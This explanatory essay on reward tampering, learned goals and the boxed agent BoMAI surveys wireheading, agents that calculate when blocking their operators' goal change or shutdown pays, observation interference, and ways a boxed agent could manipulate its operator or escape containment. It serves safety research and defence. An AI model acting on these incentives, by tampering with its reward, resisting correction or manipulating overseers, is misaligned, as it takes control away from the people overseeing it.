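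Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering, and that algorithms like Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. A test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, illustrates how the two algorithms differ. An agent looking for a gold coin can drink whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of actions it takes at random, to 0.9, which makes the coin very hard to reach. Sarsa learns from the actions its policy takes, including the random ones, so it learns that whisky leads to poor results. Q-learning estimates the value of each step as if the best possible action would follow, so its estimate ignores the later random actions.

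Ignoring the change is a defect in the whisky test, but designers need the agent to do so when a user wants to correct a bad goal. The choice between the two agents depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it themselves.

### False information

A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Its reward function would still be the one its designers wrote. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) represents this with a function that maps the reward the world would properly give to the reward the agent observes. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, the function returns 1 for any input.

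Everitt and colleagues recreate the same problem on their grid. The agent now sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. They compare this to taping a little picture over part of the camera lens. The agent collects the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

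In the camera problem, the camera exists only to deliver the reward, so the agent can cover it without losing information it needs for anything else. An agent that also needed the camera to find its way would have some reason to keep the lens clear. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the reward observations are separate from the agent's other observations.

They discuss two remedies. The first gives the reward function the whole record of the agent's actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, there is a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that sequence. On the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right and stops. But designers who know the right sequence could program it directly, so the result proves that a suitable function exists without offering a practical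 way to find one. The record also doesn't stop the agent from replacing the function, and a replaced function can no longer withhold reward.

The second remedy develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function's input is the agent's belief state, the internal summary of past events that the agent uses to make predictions. Observations then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. Three conditions have to hold.

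- The beliefs must contain the thing the designers care about. A model trained to predict observations has reason to keep track of the real diamonds only if some possible future observation would reveal them. On the grid this works, since the agent can remove the fake pictures and see the real tiles again.
- The reward function must read the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function misinterprets.
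- The function must go on reading them correctly after the model changes. Suppose a model stores its confidence that a diamond is in place as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

The last condition again raises the choice between planning for change and ignoring it. A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, or to ensure that any update comes with a matching change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no such goal if the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

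### The camera problem with a fixed goal

As before, the year has 365 days, preparation takes ten days and the chance of success is 0.9. The agent can now interfere either by rewriting the stored function so that it always returns 1 or by showing the camera a false 1. The table gives the expected total for an agent that interferes and then stops working, assuming the box falls to 0 without work.

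| Plan | Standard learner | Current function, scoring the camera reading | Current function, scoring the believed number on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 255.5 | 255.5 | 255.5 |
| Rewrite the function | 319.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 319.5 | 319.5 | 0 |

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it can still gain by covering the camera with a sheet of paper. Belief-based reward removes this gain because the agent knows that it covered the camera and that nobody is working, so it expects the box to read 0 and scores the plan accordingly.

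The agent could also interfere and then go back to work. A TI-ignoring agent that rewrites its reward function expects to do this, and values the plan at 0.9 × 0.7 × 355, or about 224. Even certain success would bring only 248.5, which is 7 less than honest work, because preparation takes ten days. Raising p therefore cannot make interference the better choice. If interference took no time and never failed, the plan would tie with honest work and the agent would be indifferent, like the ignorant agent described above. Hibbard's rule that an agent should change itself only for a strict improvement would break that tie in favor of honest work. A TI-considering agent faces no such tie, since it foresees that its later self would stop working.

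The distinction between the distal and proximal models matters again when the designers decide which part of the agent's world-model to score. Both models fit the record equally well until somebody covers the camera, so a designer could pick the wrong variable. But the designers can now use the test that counted against them in the first section. They can tape a 1 over the lens while the box shows 0.7 and look for the variable in the model that stays at 0.7. With a written utility function, the designers read the result and choose the variable themselves, so the test is only as reliable as their ability to read the model.

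### What the designers and the agent give up

Designers have to write the utility function, a difficulty that is easy to miss with the magic box because one number sums up the state of the world. Hibbard distinguishes cases by how much the designers know beforehand. In chess they know everything and can program the goal directly. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot define a model-based utility function. Most real work falls between the two, so the designers have to describe what they care about and hope the description matches something in the model the agent learns. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The description may match several things, or it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

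Describing a whole society's interests this way is much harder. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a chief executive who cannot understand the social model her company's AI has built and tells the AI only to maximise profits. The AI would then commit any harmful act whose legal consequences it could avoid. Hibbard argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically, which gives up the fixed function this design starts from.

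A model-based agent also depends on the accuracy of its model. On the page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. But a better model can also cause trouble if it no longer contains the concepts the designers used to define the goal. An agent can freeze its model to keep the meaning of its goal stable, but then it stops learning. If it keeps learning, someone must repeatedly check the link between its goal and its model.

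Researchers have worried most that these agents would resist correction. Suppose the operators realise that the box measures the wrong thing and plan to install a new function on day 100, and that work done under the new function is worth nothing by the old one. A TI-considering agent that accepts the change expects 0.7 × 100, or 70. If it spends ten days preparing to block the change and succeeds with probability 0.9, it expects about 224. Blocking is the better choice for this agent whenever its chance of success is above about 0.28, while a standard learner never gains by covering the camera if its chance of success is 0.7 or less. So an agent too weak to gain from seizing its reward might still gain from stopping its operators, and its chance of stopping them rises as it becomes more capable.

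A TI-ignoring agent expects 255.5 if it lets the operators proceed, because it plans as if it would serve the old function all year. Blocking them would only waste ten days. But ignoring the change also makes it plan poorly. It will spend day 99 on work that it abandons on day 100, and on the grid such an agent could push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its function from accidents or a stranger who wants to change it.

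Everitt, Filan and colleagues list two further drawbacks of realistic agents, which correspond to TI-considering agents. If the design lets the utility function change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. Designers also often add random exploration, which lowers expected utility in the short run. The agent may remove this exploration and could then get stuck with a wrong model of the world.

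### Ideal agents and trained ones

These results describe agents that explicitly predict states of the world and score them. Many reinforcement learners do neither and instead adjust their behaviour in response to the rewards they receive, so if an action rewrites the reward function, the next round of training rewards that action. Building a current-reward-function agent requires either a learned world-model and a planner that applies the stored reward function to the model's predictions, or a training method with the same effect.

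Everitt and colleagues analyse only the objective that training encourages. They set aside the possibility that a trained model is itself an optimiser with some other goal, and they leave for future work any agents that gather data and learn from it in separate phases. They name practical algorithms, and tests in settings where an agent can tamper, as the next step. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had proposed such a test in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Researchers can attach a delusion box to any reinforcement learning environment, though one that is a natural part of the environment would be more valuable. In a detailed enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might discover that it can bend the light around its sensors.

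## Agents that learn a goal they cannot influence

The main difficulty with a fixed utility function is that few designers could write down everything they want from an agent. An agent could instead learn its goal from people while it works. But its actions may then affect what it learns, and it could gain by steering its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Several designs try to prevent this by treating the goal as a fact that the agent cannot change, and people's behaviour as evidence about that fact.

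### Learning from what people do

Cohen and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of several approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The agent needs a likelihood, which is a rule for how probable each action is under each possible goal. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes. After each observed action, the agent raises the probability of the goals that made the action likely.

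Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive rewards from the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The older method gives the learner a fixed set of examples of human behaviour. In an assistance game, as *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* explains, the person can act in order to teach, and the robot has a reason to let them. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, considers the case where the person does not know the reward function either and learns about it from the rewards they experience.

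The robot cannot control the person's preferences in such a game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets these preferences change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins.

### Why faking the evidence should not pay

Suppose an agent forges a message in which its operators ask for something easy. A reinforcement learner might gain from a forged reward, but this agent's score depends on what the operators really want, which the message doesn't change. The agent also knows that it wrote the message, so it learns nothing about what they want.

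Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. They prove that such an agent can gain only information about the intended goal by influencing the data people provide, if those data meet the conditions that the previous section set for a stored reward function. On the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes straight to the user to find out what to collect and ignores a source it knows to be unreliable. Seeking information can still cause harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

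Similar reasoning applies to the off switch. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a robot that is unsure what a person wants can treat the person's decision to shut it down as evidence, which gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows which value is right and can stop the robot, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, this falls to 0.6 − e, so the robot does better by acting at once when e is above 0.4. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly models a person who decides based on a noisy estimate of their own utility.

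The robot has less reason to defer to its owner as it learns. Once it is 95% sure that the plan is good, it should let the owner decide only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. Overruling the owner does no harm on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but if its likelihood is wrong, the robot may be just as confident and mistaken.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability after every complete history of actions and observations.

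A process is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. A process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines the reward function, or a probability for each one, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. If R is a reward function, h the history and μ a possible environment, this means

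P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over every μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds for the expected reward function if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to follow and accepts the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would have been better by either career's standard. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a sure loss, and that any riggable process leads to one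 under some relabelling of the reward functions.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to say banking or medicine, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because if the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the right career depends on whom the child asks.

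Unriggable processes can also fail badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for a White win and a Black win. Each function still has an even chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

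Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money on one square, a stethoscope on another, and a parent on each of two more. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks nobody. The other learner treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asks her. The scores below are also based on her answer.

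| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | The other learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, and takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

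In the second row, the ordinary learner knew that both parents would say "medicine", and it avoided asking them so that the money would keep half its value. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation.

### Goals defined by what would have happened

The learner in the last column uses a counterfactual method. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write the function itself. If it is told instead to maximise the function people would have written had they never switched it on, writing its own achieves nothing. More generally, the designers choose a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

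In the previous section's example, an agent that planned for a new reward function on day 100 gained by trying to block the change if the attempt had more than about a 0.28 chance of success. A counterfactual agent gains nothing from trying, however likely it is to succeed, because blocking the operators does not alter what they would have done under the default policy. If the agent can predict the new function, it can also start working towards that function on day 1.

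But a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the operators would not have made it under the default policy. This could easily happen when the agent does something unexpected and the operators change its goal in response. Designers also have to find a default policy that leaves people free to say what they want, and the agent has to predict what they would have said under it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collect several ways to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent it. In their example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults, and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Half the customers are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 for asking to see someone's ID, and loses 1 if a human, who checks one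 customer in a hundred, finds a mistake. It earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. The robot earns about 0.50 per customer if it judges age by looks, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

One remedy is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot followed a default policy of always checking ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change what would happen under that policy, so the robot serves only people it believes are adults. The default policy doesn't have to be a good one, since always checking ID would score −1 per customer.

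This remedy does not help operators who want their actual decisions to control the robot. For them, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose counting only drinks served to customers whom a human has checked, with +1 if the customer has a valid ID and −1 if not. The robot cannot affect who gets checked, so it treats each customer as if they will be.

Another method compensates the agent when its goal changes, by making up the difference between what it would have earned under the old function and what it will earn under the new one. In the day-100 example, an agent that accepts the change can count on 70 for the first hundred days and the equivalent of 185.5 for the rest, or 255.5 in all. Blocking the change takes ten days of work and is worth at most 248.5, even if it never fails, so becoming more capable does not give the agent a reason to block it.

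Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. They note that the compensated agent would lose nothing by deleting the rule that compensates it, so it has no reason to protect that rule. They suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent would lose a little by deleting it. If the compensation arrives through the same cable as any other reward, an agent that has settled on the proximal model could forge it too.

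The designers have to settle many details before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Even the rule "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent cannot exploit.

### The model of the person

The case for direct learning assumes the agent has the right likelihood. The agent never observes the true goal, so it has no data to check the likelihood against, and the designers have to supply it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann-rational model does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. The model treats each recorded action as a person's attempt to achieve the goal, even if the agent forged the recording. An agent with the wrong likelihood may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

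Cohen's objection is about the goal the agent learns, because the agent may conclude that people acted only to have their actions recorded. In his Hear This Idea interview, he argues that such an agent would take over the recording machine so that it keeps recording suitable actions.

The camera problem shows how unsure of its goal an agent must be before it intervenes. Suppose the agent gets no reward and instead watches recordings of people working to raise the number on the box. They may have wanted a high number on the box or in the recording. Honest work is worth 255.5 in either case. The agent could also spend ten days seizing the camera, with a 0.9 chance of success, and then go back to work. This plan is worth 319.5 if the people wanted a high number in the recording and about 224 if they wanted it on the box. Seizing the camera is therefore the better plan once the agent thinks the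 recording goal is more than about 33% likely. If seizure takes one day and never fails, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

So uncertainty about the goal protects the camera only if seizing it would be bad according to the goal people actually have. The number on the box leaves out this harm, but a goal learned from human behaviour more broadly could include people's objection to losing control of their equipment. If that objection counted for as much as a year of honest work, the 0.6% threshold would rise to about 70%. Cohen thinks the agent may consider the recording an implausible goal from the start. Neither reply helps if the agent has badly misjudged what people object to.

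Counterfactual learning depends less on a likelihood. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can learn from experience how people revise a reward function and then predict how they would have revised it under the default policy. This works only if the revision process is the same in both situations, and it can take a lot of computation.

An agent with the right likelihood may still not be honest. *AssistanceZero* credits assistance games with removing incentives for deception. But Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when neither player sees everything, the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes, even if the person plays optimally. If people look only at the immediate results of their decisions, the assistant may interfere to find out what they prefer. It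 has no such reason if they play optimally or can tell it their preferences through a separate channel. A Boltzmann-rational person can create a further incentive to interfere. These assistants share the person's true goal, so interference is not always against the person's interests, but an operator who sees only the interference can't tell whether the agent shares that goal.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from evidence that nobody has tampered with. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes that she likes them will cook more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

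Their formal example has three states. An agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth a large reward M, and then returns to the common state. If M = 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, repeating the trip earns about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the agent has wrongly learned that the intermediate state is worth 1, because people were always pleased to see it get there. By its estimate, staying there earns 1 a step and repeating the trip only about 0.21, so it stays and actually earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

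Marklund and colleagues proved that a standard method can produce this error. If people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung.

The same confusion could give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown even when people want it to shut down. People will approve of each step it takes toward shutting down, and if it mistakes those steps for the goal, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Marklund and colleagues say future systems may learn to separate ends from means, but doubt that they will do so perfectly.

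## Boxed agents whose episodes end before they can affect the outside world

BoMAI, a boxed agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, keeps the ordinary goal of collecting reward, unlike the designs in the last two sections, which change the agent's goal. Its designers arrange its surroundings so that nothing it does to the outside world can raise the reward it is working for, and they give it a learning method meant to make it believe this. They call such an agent unambitious, and they know of no earlier algorithm for general intelligence that provably becomes unambitious in the long run.

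### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer first records a reward of 0 for every step left in the episode, and only then unlocks the door. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts a new episode.

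BoMAI optimizes only the current episode's reward, all of which it receives before the operator can leave. Power outside the box therefore can't increase that reward, which is why BoMAI's causal diagram shows no control incentive on the outside world.

The operator is there to judge the work and adds nothing to the safety of the design. A program could reward simple tasks, but a person has to judge whether an argument is good or a research plan is promising.

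The room must also keep information in. Cohen and colleagues sketch one that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum, and another concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot touch the machine, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If air gets into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The hardest part is the solid support that holds up the glass box, since the operator could send vibrations along it. They propose to damp the vibrations and mask what remains with noise. They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, and note that a human body blocks about one every few years.

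Boxing an agent works only if its designers have listed every way that information can travel. Cohen (2019) asked an online forum to criticise an early draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and paid for the most useful comments. One commenter objected that a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than its designers. Cohen agreed that any proof depends on a model of physics, but thought it very unlikely that an isolated person or computer could send a signal by some unknown means.

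### Planning and asking the mentor

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models and gives each a prior weight, its probability of being true before any observation. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted an observation well gain weight. At the start of an episode, it picks the single most probable model and follows the policy that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

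In some episodes a mentor, a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions instead. The probability of such an exploratory episode is

p = min{1, η × IG},

where η is a positive constant that the designers set and IG is the information the agent expects to gain. To calculate it, the agent considers every pair of a world-model and a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. If w is a pair's probability now and w′ its probability after an episode with the mentor, then

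IG = E[Σ w′ log(w′/w)], summed over every pair.

The sum is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the mentor and one episode would show which is true, IG is about 0.69, and with η = 0.5 the agent calls the mentor with probability 0.35. If the agent is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, IG is about 0.056 and the probability falls to under 0.03.

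Cohen said on the forum that a person has to do the exploring because the information-seeking policies he had considered would make the agent insatiably curious. Such an agent, he said, would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this was not a "weird cheat code".

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI asks for help less and less and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They assume that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that its prior has finite entropy, meaning finite uncertainty.

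The limited-exploration theorem concerns p_i, the probability of exploring in episode i:

E[Σ p_i²] < ∞, summed over all episodes.

An agent that begins with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. If it explores in episode i with probability p_i, and expects to gain information IG when it explores, then its expected gain in that episode is at least p_i × IG. Because p_i is at most η × IG, this gain is at least p_i²/η. The expected sum of p_i² over all episodes is therefore at most η times the entropy of the prior, divided by the prior weights of the true world and the true mentor policy. If this bound is B, the expected number of episodes in which the agent explores with probability 10% or more is at most 100B.

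For the human-level theorem, let V_i^B be BoMAI's expected reward in episode i and V_i^h the reward the mentor would get:

lim inf (V_i^B − V_i^h) ≥ 0 as i → ∞, with probability 1.

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin only a finite number of times. The proof shows that the agent's most probable model comes to predict correctly what happens when either the agent or the mentor acts. Since the agent chooses the policy that is best according to its model, it cannot keep choosing one worse than the mentor's.

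Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do much better than that. They argue that if the operator supplies enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was not very good at studying the disease. They add that designers satisfied with its performance could dismiss the mentor, but would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

These two theorems do not depend on the room and would also hold for the same algorithm on a computer connected to the internet, so they are evidence only of the algorithm's competence.

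### The memory cell

Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in their own design, described in the section on causal diagrams. BoMAI may settle on a memory-cell model, in which its reward is whatever a cell in the computer's memory holds, even if the cell changes after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into causing such a change.

Time, rather than a sheet of paper, now separates the distal and proximal models. Both models fit the record until somebody tampers with the memory, so the accurate predictions that the human-level theorem relies on do not rule out the wrong model. Cohen told the forum that it had taken him months to notice the problem.

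The mistaken belief would do more damage here than in the original camera problem. Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.7 at each, for a total of 7. An agent that believes the memory-cell model can work honestly at every step and also plant a suggestion that the operator acts on after leaving. If the suggestion works, with probability p, the altered record shows a total of 10. Otherwise it still shows 7. The expected total is 10p + 7(1 − p), which is more than 7 whenever p is above 0. Keeping the episode short doesn't prevent this, because the change in the record covers steps already played.

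### A penalty on memory

The remedy is to make the agent less likely to adopt any model in which the outside world changes during an episode. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads the agent's actions from a tape and writes out observations and rewards. It also has two working tapes. One has ℓ cells. The other is unlimited, but the machine can move along it only between episodes, so during an episode it has only the ℓ cells to work with.

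This limit does not constrain a correct model much. During an episode, the model has to track only the room, which has a limited number of states, and it can compute everything that happened outside after the episode ends. The memory-cell model has to output the reward for each step before the episode ends, and that reward depends on what the operator will do later in the outside world, so the model must also represent the outside world within the ℓ cells.

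The agent's prior weight for a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5 and the memory-cell model needs 100 more cells than the correct one, the penalty makes it about 10^30 times less likely at the start. Evidence does not change this ratio while the two models make the same predictions.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts matches some quantity in the real world that the agent's actions in that episode cannot influence by way of the outside world. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any model that is not benign, yet predicts almost perfectly what will happen under the agent's actual policy, uses more memory within an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. The eventual-benignity theorem follows:

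lim P(from some episode on, the most probable model is always benign) = 1 as β → 0.

In the proof, the agent's most probable model is almost perfectly accurate about the agent's own behaviour from some episode on. If β is small enough, that model also probably uses no more memory than the true one from some episode on. In that case the model must be benign, because, by assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more memory than the true one.

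The theorem gives certainty only in the limit as β goes to 0, and its proof indicates how small β might have to be. Suppose the program for the true world is 1,000 bits long, giving it a weight of 2^−1000 before the memory penalty. The proof then bounds the chance of failure below 1% only if β is below about 2^−1007. Such a small β also shrinks the prior weight of the true world, which enormously raises the bound on exploration. Both bounds are worst cases, and an actual agent might work with a much larger β and explore far less, but the theorems don't give designers a way to calculate a practical setting.

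Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the journal version of the paper, close a gap in the prior. A Turing machine can also hold information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is worth one more memory cell. The conference paper charged only for cells. The journal version charges for ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states, and gives the full formula for the weight:

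w ∝ β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. It also proves that this prior has finite entropy, which the earlier paper had simply required. The assumption and the theorem about benign models are the same in both.

### How plausible the assumption is

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea that a larger environment takes more memory to model. They took ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems, and found the smallest neural network that scored above the public leaderboard's median for each. They measured network size by the width of the widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables that describe the task's state. A task with two state variables needed a width of 20, tasks with eight needed 64 or 128, and two walking tasks with 24 needed 400 and 1,600.

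The trend is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The two walking tasks have the same number of variables, but their networks differ fourfold in width, and a task with three variables needed a width of only 8. The networks were also just the ones the leaderboard's contributors happened to have built. The assumption requires that modelling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modelling the room alone, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on such a comparison. They present the exercise as showing that researchers can test the assumption.

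In the forum thread, David Krueger raised the concern that an operator deciding how to respond will think about what happens after the door opens, so a model that predicts the operator well must already represent some of the outside future and could reuse that computation. Cohen answered that no operator imagines everything that matters for later episodes, so modelling the outside world would still take extra computation. They were discussing a draft that penalised computing time, but the same question applies to a penalty on memory. That penalty depends on a model of the outside world needing extra memory, and the more of the world the operator has in mind, the less extra memory it needs.

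### Before the agent becomes benign

The theorem gives no bound on how many episodes pass before the agent's model is reliably benign. When the commenter Wei Dai asked for one, Cohen had none. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same thread that the guarantee also assumes nothing irreversible happens before the model becomes benign.

One commenter argued that this makes the result less impressive than it looks. Each time an agent with the wrong model tries to tamper, the two models make different predictions and the wrong one loses weight, so the agent can act on it only a finite number of times. A theorem about the limit would then hold even without a remedy for the memory cell, because it allows the agent to learn from attempts that might be disastrous. Cohen replied that he had restricted himself to a design whose safety does not depend on such attempts, and that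 the proof shows the agent's predictions about untested actions become harmless without anyone testing them. This is an advantage of the design, but it depends entirely on the Space Requirements Assumption.

For the period before the limit, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that the mentor can teach this repeatedly during exploratory episodes. They expect the agent to learn it long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. However, these episodes are also consistent with the memory-cell model. The cell kept holding a 0 after the door opened in each of them, so an agent could still believe that a later change to the cell would count as reward.

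The most probable model might also be dangerous for a different reason. A world-model is a program, and a short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Wei Dai won his largest prize for suggesting that the inhabitants might work out that somebody is using their universe to make predictions. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on their predictions, then give false ones that led it to manipulate the operator for their benefit. Cohen replied that such a program contains an accurate predictor plus a plan to deceive, so the accurate predictor alone should be simpler and faster. Wei Dai answered that a good predictor may take far longer to describe than the beings who would invent it. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that such models would dominate the draft's prior at about one in five, which he called very high.

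He later replaced that prior with the penalty on memory, which does not obviously solve the problem, because the penalty does not apply to computation between episodes. The inhabitants could do their thinking then and carry only a compact predictor into the episode. Each false prediction would reduce their program's weight, so in the limit they would have to stop, but they might need to succeed only once.

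BoMAI is also impossible to run. Its collection of models has to include an accurate simulation of the whole world, and it plans by searching every possible sequence of actions. Cohen told the forum that a practical version would use a search that needs less computation, and that somebody would have to check whether the approximation brought back the danger. Cohen and colleagues compare their algorithm to minimax, an idealised method for playing games that long preceded the Go and chess program AlphaZero. The comparison is fair for competence, but the safety proof relies on an explicit prior over Turing machines, and a trained neural network has no equivalent that designers could set.

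### What the agent can do to the operator

"Benign" refers only to the agent's effect on the outside world. Wei Dai objected to the word because the agent would still manipulate the operator into giving maximum reward if it could, and Cohen replaced it with "unambitious" in the paper's title.

In the camera problem, suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the operator reads the number on the box and types it in as the reward. Honest work again earns 7. To reach any equipment outside, the agent has to get the door open, and every remaining step then gives a reward of 0. If it spends three steps persuading the operator to leave, it gets no reward for the episode, whatever its chance of success outside. This holds at every value of p and s, as long as the agent believes the room works as intended.

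The agent can also try to persuade the operator to type 1. If this takes one step and succeeds nine times in ten, its expected reward is 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, which is more than honest work brings. The room moves the problem from the camera to the operator. The inequality from the first section still applies unchanged, and a more capable agent is more persuasive.

Cohen and colleagues consider deception a tolerable failure, because people who discover it can change the setup and try again, which they could not do after a catastrophe. They suggest asking for a solution in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, so that the operators judge better with each round. Wei Dai objected that the counterargument is also optimised to sound good, so the operators would have to ask for an argument against that too, and end up searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand. Cohen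 agreed that the search is exponential, but expected the operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning until correct reasoning became the easiest way to convince them.

Another commenter concluded that the design will never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen accepted this. He expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, and proposed a second person in the room who watches the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis, or a persuasive world view that makes the operator generous, would be the best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough.

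Wei Dai worried more that an operator may leave with a very persuasive but mistaken philosophy and spread it, even though the agent never aimed at that. Cohen compared this to the first nuclear explosion, when people were right to ask whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He thought a catastrophe unlikely when nothing is optimising for one, but said that nobody could rule out such side effects, since an answer is useful only through its effects outside.

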